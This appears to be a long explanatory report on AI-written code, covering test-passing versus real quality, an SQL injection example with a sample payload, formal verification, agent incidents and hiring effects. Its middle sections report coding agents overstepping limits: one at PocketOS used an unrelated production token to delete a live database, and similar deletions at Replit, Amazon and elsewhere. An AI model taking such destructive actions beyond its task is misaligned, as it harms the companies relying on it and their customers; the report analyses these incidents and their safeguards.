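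Weak demand is harder to measure inside a firm. An agent can write ten discount rules in an afternoon, but the shop needs only one. The best evidence for this explanation comes from the app stores, where more apps appeared but people didn't use apps more. That evidence may not apply to firms, because anyone can publish an app, while someone proposing a project at a company usually has to persuade a manager that it is worthwhile.

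Some of the gap may close with time. He and colleagues compare AI with the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which paid off only after a delay and once firms had reorganised their work around them. Their company needed ten months to reach its target, despite its advantages. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, so a firm that adopted agents that January contributes at most three months of results, and many new features take longer than that to finish.

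## Whether code that passes its tests is good software

Counts of lines, merged changes and releases don't measure the code's quality. The Next Web raised this objection to Brockman's 80%, crediting Gary Marcus with the point that "code which compiles and passes the tests it was given" may not be "correct, secure, maintainable, well-architected software". The wording is The Next Web's, but Marcus endorsed it in his newsletter the same day, calling the sentence "a paraphrased quote from me".

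He himself wrote that predicting the next word gets AI surprisingly far in writing code but less far in making sure the code is robust. He also thought Brockman had more or less conceded the point. That is a generous reading, because although Brockman called AI "very jagged" on the Big Technology podcast, in the same answer he gave writing code as an example of what "the AI can just do".

Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

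1. A test suite tries only a small sample of the inputs a program will meet.
2. Companies train coding agents, and engineers instruct them, to make tests pass.
3. Security, maintainability and good design also take judgement.
4. So even if AI writes most of a company's code, most of the engineering may still be left to do.

The conclusion would hold even if AI wrote excellent code, because developers spend so little of their week writing code. The three claims before it matter more for deciding how far to trust AI's code.

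### Three passing tests and two faults

Suppose an agent at the online shop writes a function, a named piece of code that other parts of the program can use, to apply vouchers. It looks up the voucher in the shop's database and takes off the percentage stored there:

```
def price_after_voucher(db, total, code):
    query = f"SELECT percent FROM vouchers WHERE code = '{code}'"
    row = db.execute(query).fetchone()
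    if row is None:
        return total
    return total - total * row[0] / 100
```

The agent also writes three sensible tests, and the function passes them all. Then a customer buys a lamp for €19.99:

| Order total | Voucher | Correct price | Function's answer | In the test suite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | SPRING10 (10% off) | €90 | €90 | Yes |
| €80 | HALF50 (50% off) | €40 | €40 | Yes |
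| €100 | NOSUCH (no such voucher) | €100 | €100 | Yes |
| €19.99 | SPRING10 (10% off) | €17.99 | €17.991 | No |

The function never rounds, so with a 10% voucher it gives a price that includes a fraction of a cent, which nobody can pay, unless the order total is a multiple of 10 cents. That affects nine out of ten order totals. The tests didn't reveal this because their author chose round numbers, as people tend to do.

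The security fault is in the line that begins with `query`, which pastes whatever the customer typed into a command to the database. A customer who types `' UNION SELECT 100 --` in the voucher box closes the quotation and adds a command of their own. The database returns a discount of 100%, so the order is free. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the command. Running thousands more tests with ordinary vouchers would not reveal the fault.

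Both repairs are short. The engineer can round the result to the nearest cent and send the customer's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats it as part of the command. But if the shop doesn't allow vouchers on top of its automatic 10% discount, there is a third problem, because the function doesn't prevent customers from combining them. That fault lies in how the function fits into the checkout, so testing the function alone would not reveal it.

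Better tests would catch some of these faults. In fuzzing, a program runs the software on huge numbers of odd inputs and records any crashes. A fuzzer would soon try an apostrophe, which would crash the faulty query and lead an engineer to the right line. It would miss the rounding fault, because a price of €17.991 doesn't crash anything.

The rounding fault is a logic bug, which means the software runs normally but violates a rule about how it should behave. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To detect one, somebody first has to state the rule, for example that every price is a whole number of cents. Language models can help find logic bugs, and of the four methods Anthropic tried, the simplest ones worked best.

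### What training and instructions reward

Tests are convenient for training AI because a computer can run them in seconds and score the answer without a person. *GenAI Code Quality*, a post on the consultant's blog Agile Pain Relief, reports that researchers from a project called GENIUS concluded that training focuses on whether code compiles and passes its tests, and does not reward code that is easy to maintain. This account is second-hand and may not describe the newest models. OpenAI has worked on preparing its models for messy, real code bases, which suggests that it had noticed the limits of tidy exercises.

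There is better evidence about how engineers instruct agents. Brockman asked OpenAI's teams for tests that run quickly, and Lopopolo's team turned reviewers' comments into automatic checks. An agent that works until all the checks pass may neglect whatever they don't cover. But a team can add checks for unsafe database commands or for three copies of the same discount rule, so working to pass tests can also improve security and design.

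Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI pointed out that the tests in open-source pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. A different solution to the same problem may fail them.

### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026) measured how often code that passes its tests is good enough to merge. It paid four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written pull requests for three Python projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to grade solutions to real problems from open-source projects. 265 of the pull requests had passed those tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

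Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged long before. They accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose solutions maintainers would merge 34% of the time scored 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when tests did. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. More seriously, others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem. Overly strict tests seem to have been a smaller problem. METR had maintainers review 31 failed changes across 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

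The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage in one way, because they got a single attempt while human authors usually revise after comments. A commenter on Marcus's post, who described being chief software architect of a messaging app, said the AI's first attempts duplicated code it should have reused. With constant correction, the commenter claimed to produce two or three times as much code without any loss of quality. That is one person's unverified estimate, but METR also thought that better instructions could solve many of the problems its maintainers had found.

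The study was lenient in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks.

The models were old by the end of 2026. Even the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out before the models Willison credits with the turning point of November 2025. METR found that Sonnet 4.5 differed from Claude Opus 4 mostly in the quality of its code, so the gap may have narrowed since. The maintainers' verdicts did seem to improve about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

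These results cast more doubt on benchmark scores than on Pichai's 75% figure for Google. That figure includes only approved code, so it should mostly exclude changes like those the maintainers rejected. The results are more relevant to a team like Lopopolo's, where an agent can merge a change that no person has reviewed.

### AI-written code in real projects

Mao and colleagues examined the AI code that ends up in public projects after developers have selected and edited it. They matched each piece of code labelled as AI's work with up to two pieces of human code from the same project, dating from before its first known use of AI. The human code was in the same language and of similar length where possible. On most of the 77 measures of the code itself, the AI and human code differed little or not at all.

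| Measure | AI-labelled code | Matched human code |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 1,000 lines | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| High-risk alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.514 | 0.52 |
| Duplicated lines | 14.3% | 27.6% |
| Days until another developer changed the code | 28.3 | 11.2 |

The alerts come from CodeQL, a program that searches code for patterns associated with faults. About half of the alerts in each group concern unused code, which is untidy but mostly harmless, and including them makes AI's advantage look bigger than it is. Without them, the figures are roughly 5.6 for AI and 6.6 for people. AI's code and people's code barely differed in high-risk alerts overall, though AI's did worse in C and JavaScript and better in Python and Java.

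The maintenance results were less favourable to AI. AI-involved commits differed little from others in the first week, but over 30 and 90 days their code drew more edits from more people and took longer to stabilise. A minority of commits accounted for most of this. The extra edits may have been repairs, or developers may have been extending parts of the program that were still new. Either way, early signs such as a low rate of reverts can mislead.

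The sample probably represents chatbot use better than agent use. ChatGPT was the most common tool, and the AI-involved commits were smaller than human ones, whereas *Agentic Much?* found that commits made with agents tended to be larger. Programmers who label AI's work may also be more careful than those who don't.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied newer tools, including agents. The researchers collected 302,579 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 fairly popular GitHub projects and ran fault-finding programs on the code before and after each commit. They attributed a fault to the AI if it appeared only after the commit and was on a line the commit had changed.

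| Kind of fault | Faults introduced | Commits that introduced at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Code smells (signs that code will be hard to maintain) | 432,748 | 8.5% |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 0.5% |
| Security | 22,687 | 1.7% |

These programs found no new faults in about 91% of the commits. The researchers checked a sample of the reported faults by hand and found that around one in seven were false alarms. The programs also fail to detect some real faults, probably including a missing rounding step like the one in the voucher function.

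AI's commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about one and a half times as many security faults as they removed. Anyone who mostly adds code will tend to add more faults than they remove, so this isn't enough to show that AI is careless about security. Without a comparison group of human commits, the study can't show whether people would have done better.

Of the faults the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. In one project, the coding agent Devin used a variable that didn't exist, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer took 42 days to fix the fault, although any test that ran the line would have caught it. In a Microsoft project, GitHub Copilot wrote code that pasted text from the user into a database command, the same fault as in the voucher function. Tests with ordinary inputs would not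 have caught it, and it stayed in the project for several weeks.

### Security figures from companies that sell security

Veracode, which sells security testing, reported in 2025 that AI-generated code passed its security checks only 55% of the time. *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) put this next to Pichai's 75% figure, under a headline that said only 55% "passes security checks". A reader could conclude that about a third of Google's new code is insecure (75% × 45%).

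The sum is meaningless because Veracode's figure covers AI-generated code in general, not Google's, and doesn't measure how many flaws remain after Google's engineers have reviewed and tested a change. The figure also predates the models of 2026.

Other companies with something to sell make similar claims. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, reported 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human-written code, according to Agile Pain Relief. IBM, which sells security software, says security flaws seem to persist even as the models improve. These companies may be right, and flaws could well persist if training rewards working code more than safe code. But Mao and colleagues, who had no such product to sell, found about as many high-risk alerts in human-written code as in AI-generated code.

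### Faults in code that people wrote

Marcus's objection applies to people's code too. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious security flaws in open-source software in early 2026, which decades of expert review and millions of hours of fuzzing had missed. Much of that code must predate AI coding tools.

A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, flagged 23,019 possible flaws in 281 projects. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by late May and confirmed 1,726, or about 91%. No one outside Anthropic had looked at the other 21,119. The reviewed flaws may not be typical, so the 91% may not hold for the rest.

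Fixing vulnerabilities takes longer than finding them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight. AI can make old code safer, but only as fast as people or other agents can confirm and repair what it finds. Companies face the same review bottleneck with new code.

A fair comparison is between AI's code and the code people would have written instead. The evidence from real projects shows that passing tests is a weak sign of quality, whoever wrote the code, but it doesn't show that AI's code is much worse than people's.

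### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification is a more ambitious answer to the objection. An engineer states a property as a mathematical claim about the program, then proves that it holds for every permitted input. Testing can't do that because there are too many inputs to try. A ten-byte input, roughly ten characters, has about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need some 38 million years to get through them.

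Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. One of the best-known covers seL4, the core of an operating system, and took experts years even though seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of code. In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that the cost is no longer prohibitive.

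The researchers took the libraries' existing fuzz tests and turned their expected outcomes into formal claims. Each claim was that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proof, and Rocq, a proof-checking program, verified it. Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, because Rocq rejects a proof with a faulty step.

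The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. While working on them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs make the program write past the end of its allotted memory.

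This is strong evidence that AI can produce code that does more than pass a few tests. But the guarantee holds only for 239 entry points (the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library) and for a model of one type of processor running one task at a time. EconoTimes noted that it doesn't rule out other bugs in the same libraries. A program can also finish normally with the wrong answer, as the voucher function does when it returns €17.991.

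OpenNET reported that, in the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, conforms to its published standard. This is closer to proving that a program does its job, but it was possible only because people had written down exactly what zlib should do, and few companies have such a document for their checkout software.

### A valid proof of the wrong claim

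*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains what a proof checker can't verify. A proof may be about a model of the program that doesn't match the real code. The specification, which states what the program should do, may also not match what anyone wants. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but their examples are persuasive on their own.

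One example is the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45, because adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. An AI system translated the claim into formal language but specified that *x* must be a natural number. No natural number gives 3^x = 5, so the translated claim covers no cases. In logic, any statement about no cases counts as true, so the false claim became provable.

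Mistakes like this are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% meant the same as the originals. In another test, AI models wrote formal descriptions of real computer systems with almost perfect syntax, but the descriptions matched the code only about 46% of the time. Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided mismatches between description and code by proving claims about the compiled programs themselves, and they took those claims from tests that people already used.

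The shop could have the same problem. Suppose an engineer asks for proof that the voucher function never returns a price below zero or above the order total. An agent could write a function whose only line is `return 0` and correctly prove that it meets this requirement, but the shop would then charge nothing for its goods.

A fuller specification would prevent that, but somebody still has to decide what goes into it. An agent could prove that a customer who buys two lamps with the 10% discount and returns one always gets €54 back, but only the sales manager can say that the refund should have been €48. A proof also can't show whether the next engineer will understand the code.

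Good software therefore still takes judgement, but in fewer parts of the work than before. For example, once people have stated that a program must not crash, an AI can sometimes prove that it won't. AI may also become good at reviewing designs and specifications, so work that takes judgement may not always need a person. But AI isn't reliable at this yet. In a study of AI-written specifications that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

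Tests and proofs also apply only to the finished code and don't limit what an agent does while it works. An agent with access to a live system can do serious damage without merging any code, as happened at PocketOS, where one deleted the production database.

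## The deletion of PocketOS's production database

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database while working on another task. The founder, Jer Crane, described the accident the next day in a long post on X, and most press reports rely on that post.

### From a login problem to a deleted database

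Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

1. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging. It ran into a credential mismatch, which means that a password or key was not the one the system expected.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from its hosting company, Railway.
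3. For that it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a key. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
4. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway instructions.
5. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. The recent backups disappeared too.

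The core of the request was a single line:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. He doesn't say whether that includes the search for the token.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Crane wrote his post on Saturday 25 April, said the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", and placed it one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. Some reports have the date wrong, including Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which puts the deletion on "Friday, April 25", although that day was a Saturday.

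Railway published its own account four days after the accident, in a post by one of its engineers, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It confirms the most important facts, but a hosting company can't see what happens in a customer's editor, so several details rest on Crane alone:

| Part of the story | Source |
|---|---|
| One API request deleted a production volume | Crane and Railway |
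| The token gave access to PocketOS's whole account | Crane and Railway |
| The API deleted the volume at once, with no way to undo it | Crane and Railway |
| The agent was working in staging and met a credential mismatch | Crane |
| The token was in an unrelated file, and its purpose was to manage web addresses | Crane |
| The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old | Crane |
| The agent's written explanation | Crane |

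### A weekend without three months of data

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and PocketOS's customers had no record of who they were. The company restored its three-month-old backup, which got the software running again but was missing every reservation and new account made since then. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

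Crane had been waiting 30 hours for a clear answer from Railway when he published his post, and by then the software was already running on the old data. Many reports instead describe a 30-hour outage. The recent data came back on Sunday, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026).

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. But Crane had alerted him publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and Cooper had replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". The delay disrupted most of the weekend for PocketOS's customers. A Railway spokeswoman attributed much of it to a support engineer who believed that someone was already working on the request (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

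Railway has since changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, during which the customer can undo it. It also delays the deletion of backups and has promised to make clearer how much access each token gives. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the accident when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). ABC's report mentions new guardrails at Cursor, but the measures it describes are Railway's.

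### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. In its answer, which most headlines used, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given".

The agent's answer is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model answers such a question the way it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation so far. That conversation contained the rules, the command, and a question from a user who had just lost his database. An apology listing the broken rules is a very likely continuation, whatever led to the command. The Daily WTF, a site that collects stories of software failures, wrote that the right question would also get the model to confess to killing President Kennedy. Live Science added that AI agents can tell users what they seem to want to hear.

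A record of the session from before the deletion would be better evidence. It might show which files the agent opened, whether it looked up the volume, and anything it wrote about its plan. Crane published the command and the confession but not the rest of the session. Futurism noted that his account relies heavily on the AI's own diagnosis.

The confession is still useful where it can be checked. It quotes a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them, and Crane says this matches the instructions Cursor gives its agent. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command. Some reports dropped the word "git", which made the rule look like a ban on all destructive commands. The agent didn't break the rule as written, though a sensible engineer would have understood its intent. The confession's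 opening words, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", look like a quotation from PocketOS's own rules, but that rule is so general that it's hard to say what obeying it would have involved.

### Who was to blame

Crane blamed Railway most, then Cursor. Railway blamed a "rogue customer AI" with too powerful a token, but also admitted faults of its own. The Daily WTF thought all of them had failed and that Crane should also have blamed his own company.

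The argument for blaming the agent is that it was given a staging task, met an obstacle, and used a key it hadn't been given to delete a production database nobody had mentioned. A junior engineer who did that would be in serious trouble. Crane stressed that he was paying for the best model on the market, but Opus 4.6 had stopped being Anthropic's flagship about a week earlier. David Gerard, who writes the sceptical newsletter Pivot to AI, told Chandler that no amount of added rules can make language models reliable. If he is right, the blame belongs to whoever let such a system get access to a production key.

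Cursor's share of the blame is the hardest to judge. Crane quotes its documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. The Daily WTF replied that, according to the same documentation, Cursor asks for approval before an agent uses an outside service unless the customer has turned that off, and that teams like PocketOS do turn it off. PocketOS may have done so, but The Daily WTF gives no evidence of it. The agent also sent its request with an ordinary terminal command, not through the connection to outside services that this part of the documentation covers. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS let the agent run terminal commands without asking.

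Crane wrote that every Railway token can do everything. Abdelwahab answered that Railway had narrower tokens, including some limited to one project and one environment, but that its website didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF tested the tokens and found that even the narrowest can do anything within its environment. A token limited to staging would therefore have protected the live database, so Crane was wrong that every token can do everything. But Crane was mostly right about the danger, because PocketOS wanted to manage web addresses, presumably those of its live service, and a token that could do this in production could also have deleted the production volume.

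Railway looks worst for how its API handled deletions. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions through the API had no such delay. Railway had evidently recognised the risk, yet left this protection out of the API. Crane wanted the API to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as typing the volume's name or answering an email. The Daily WTF was sceptical, because most hosting companies treat a valid key as proof that the customer intended the request. A delay would address both concerns better, since automatic scripts would keep working and a person would still have time to notice a mistaken deletion.

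Crane also accused Railway of storing backups inside the volume they were meant to protect. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The recovery shows that copies survived somewhere. Railway says that it keeps off-site backups for disasters and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. PocketOS couldn't see or restore those backups itself, so they were of little use to it until Sunday.

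When critics said Crane had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age. But an agent that can read a company's files can use any key it finds in them. Crane conceded this in a reply quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." He compared himself to a driver who discovers that his car has no airbags. The comparison fits the missing delay, which a customer could hardly have foreseen, but it fits the backups less well because PocketOS had a copy from three months earlier and could have kept making them.

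I would put the agent's decision first as a cause, and Railway's missing delay first among the things that somebody should have fixed beforehand.

### Reviewing code and authorising actions

The agent deleted PocketOS's production database without proposing or merging any change to the code, so there was no pull request to review and no new code to test. Even strict code review would not have prevented the deletion, and neither would OpenAI's rule that a human is responsible for all merged code.

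Code review can prevent harm because faulty code does nothing until it is released. If an agent at the online shop writes a faulty discount rule, a reviewer can catch it before the company releases the change. But if the same agent has a key to the live order database, it can delete last month's orders while trying to get a test to run, and reviewers would find out only afterwards. Controlling an agent's actions means deciding beforehand which systems it can reach, what it may do there, and which steps need a person's approval. A company can review code carefully and still give agents too much access, and Google's 75% figure covers only the code.

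Some tools, such as Terraform, list the changes they are about to make to servers and databases so that a person can review them first. In March 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course website DataTalks.Club, described an accident in which he had let Anthropic's Claude Code use Terraform both to list the changes and to make them. The agent created duplicates by mistake, tried to remove them, and deleted the production database. Amazon's cloud division, which hosted the site, recovered the data within 24 hours. Grigorev concluded that he had removed his last safeguard by letting the agent approve the changes as well as make them. He added backups, daily tests that they can be restored, and settings that block deletion. Chandler noticed that none of these repairs involved the agent.

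### Which safeguards would have worked

| Safeguard | Effect on this deletion |
|---|---|
| Written instructions to the agent | PocketOS had them, and they failed |
| Code review and tests | None, because no code changed |
| No production key on the computer | Would have stopped it, unless the agent found another key |
| A token limited to staging | Would have stopped it |
| A token limited to web addresses | Would have stopped it, but Railway didn't offer one |
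| A person approving each command | Would probably have stopped it |
| A 48-hour delay on deletion | Would have let PocketOS undo it the same afternoon |
| A daily backup at another company | Would have limited the loss to a day's data |

Requiring human approval would probably have prevented the deletion, but the person might have missed the danger. The word `volumeDelete` should alarm anyone, but the volume's name was a string of letters and numbers that didn't identify it as production. Someone who had already approved forty harmless commands that day and believed the agent was working in staging might have approved this one.

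Only the limits on keys and the delay would have worked without anyone paying attention. They would also protect against a tired employee or a thief with a stolen password. Crane similarly called written rules advisory and wanted hosting companies to enforce the limits themselves.

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, which builds software for people who may not be programmers, deleted data from a customer's production database during what was supposed to be a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable. Replit then automatically separated development databases from production ones, improved its tools for undoing changes and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. These changes did not protect PocketOS, because its agent came from a different company and ran on another firm's servers.

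### Amazon's disputed outages

The Financial Times reported that Amazon has had failures of both kinds. The earlier one, in December 2025, resembles the one at PocketOS. Engineers at Amazon's cloud division let its coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which cited four people familiar with the matter.

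Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls—not AI" (CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). It said that the event affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that a second outage in the newspaper's report never happened (Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*). Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true, because an agent chose a drastic step and the access controls allowed it. A senior employee quoted in The Stack called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

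In the later case, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours in March 2026, and the company blamed an erroneous "software code deployment", according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that a briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote in an email that he planned to have senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, Fortune (2026) reported.

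Amazon disputed the central point, saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of them. It also said that the Financial Times had corrected parts of its report. In the incident that involved AI tools, Amazon's systems had let an engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* adds that, by Amazon's account, the engineer had acted on inaccurate information.

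Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has good reason to play down their part. But only Amazon has the full records, and the note listed AI-assisted changes as one factor in a series of incidents, not as the cause of the six-hour outage. The outage is therefore a poor example of AI-written code getting past review and taking down a website, though the planned approvals suggest that managers were worried about that happening. More senior reviewers could help catch faulty code, but they wouldn't have stopped Kiro in December or Cursor's agent in April.

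### How often agents do this

Such reports have continued. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. Each case shows that an accident is possible and, if the details are good, how it happened. These reports can't be used to estimate how likely such accidents are, because nobody has counted the times an agent had similar access and did no harm.

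If agents carried out ten million tasks a week and one in a million ended in a serious deletion, there would be ten such accidents a week. That would be enough for regular coverage on technology sites, although most programmers would never see one. The true rate could also be much higher than the news suggests, because companies rarely disclose that they have lost their customers' data. Crane did disclose his company's loss, in a post that ABC counted as having more than 6.8 million views.

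Collections of incidents don't solve this. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI agent or chatbot did something covert, deceptive or unrequested. Chandler took the count as a sign that such behaviour had increased, but the use of agents grew quickly in the same months, so the number of cases could have risen even if agents had become safer. The count also includes much more than deleted databases.

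The entries can be unreliable. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes the Cyber Security News article with the impossible Friday. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, from a monitor run by the OECD, an international economic organisation, has an AI-written summary. It reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, lists real estate as one of the industries concerned, and doesn't mention that Railway recovered the data.

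Calculating a usable rate would require records from the companies that run agents or host their customers' systems. Railway, for example, could count how many deletions agents request through its API and how many of those deletions customers undo within the new 48-hour window. Crane told ABC that he would keep using AI every day and that he had thought he was protected.

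## Whether companies are hiring fewer programmers

When Semafor reported Google's figure that AI writes 75% of its new code, it came close to concluding that such a company needs far fewer programmers. It repeated a claim that AI was making junior engineers "an endangered species". Its two examples were that Snap had reached 65% AI-generated code and "immediately cut planned headcount", and that employment among younger software developers had fallen by 20% since late 2022. Both examples have a factual basis, but AI-written code may explain only part of each.

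### How cheaper software can cost jobs or create them

Suppose the online shop has ten engineers who each finish 20 changes a month, and AI halves the work each change takes. If the shop still wants 200 changes a month, it needs only five engineers.

But the shop may want more changes now that they cost less. A wedding-list feature that would bring in €15,000 was not worth building when it took €20,000 of engineers' time, but it is at €10,000. If enough projects like this become worthwhile that the shop wants 400 changes a month, it keeps all ten engineers. If it wants 480, it has to hire two more. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) includes the general point that higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending partly on how strongly demand responds to it.

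Halving the work is also a generous assumption. If AI writes 75% of the code but makes engineers only about 12% faster, because writing code takes up so little of their week, the shop could do the same work with about nine engineers instead of ten. Demand would have to grow by only 12% to keep the tenth employed. Agents that also test and debug could save more labour, while slow reviews could cancel the saving. The AI share of a company's code is a poor guide to how many engineers it needs, because that number depends on the labour saved across the whole job.

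### Snap's reasons for cutting 1,000 jobs

On 15 April 2026, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told staff in *Organizational Changes at Snap* (2026) that job cuts would affect about 1,000 people, including 16% of full-time employees, and that the company was closing more than 300 open roles. He wanted to reduce yearly costs by more than $500 million and make a profit. He also wrote that AI reduces repetitive work and helps teams move faster, and that small groups using it had already made progress on several products.

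The memo doesn't mention the 65%. That figure came from an update to investors in the same week, according to Information Age. Semafor's use of "immediately" makes it look as if one announcement led to the other.

Snap had other reasons to cut jobs. The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026) reported that the activist investor Irenic Capital Management had published a letter two weeks earlier urging the company to use AI to eliminate about 1,000 roles. Snap had never made a sustained profit, and it had already cut 20% of its staff in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and another 10% in February 2024. The heaviest losses in 2026 were in the product and partnerships teams. If AI's ability to write code had been the main reason, engineering would probably have lost the most, although a product team may include some engineers.

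AI may have made the cuts easier to carry out, but Snap would probably have cut many jobs without it. Investors would rather hear that a company has become more efficient than that it can't afford its staff, so companies have a reason to emphasise AI. Snap's shares rose about 8% on news of the cuts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called this kind of explanation "AI washing" and said that fewer than 1% of job losses in 2025 were directly attributable to AI. He has an interest in this question, because OpenAI sells the technology that others are blaming.

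The Next Web also reported that companies cut more than 45,000 technology jobs worldwide in the first three months of 2026, and that AI was "the driving force" in at least one in five cases. Figures like this usually depend on the reasons companies give, so they can't show how many of the jobs companies would have kept without AI.

### Hiring at Google and OpenAI

Google's parent company, Alphabet, added staff while AI's share of Google's code was rising. In June 2025 Pichai said he would keep adding engineers at least into 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet CEO Expects to Keep Hiring Engineers as AI Advances* (2025). dev.ua's *The AI boom did not prevent Google from increasing its staff* reported that Alphabet's staff grew by 6% over the next year, from 187,103 to 198,933. More than 4,000 of that increase came in the second quarter of 2026, when Pichai announced the 75% figure.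 These totals cover all employees, so the number of engineers may have grown at a different rate or fallen.

OpenAI reportedly planned to grow much faster. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that the company wanted to go from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026. The planned hires included engineers, but also sales and research staff.

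OpenAI and Alphabet are among the companies that have gained most from the AI boom, and demand for their products has risen much faster than demand for most software. They might have hired even more engineers if AI had written none of their code. Still, Alphabet's growth shows that a company doesn't have to shrink when AI writes most of its code.

### Young workers in the payroll data

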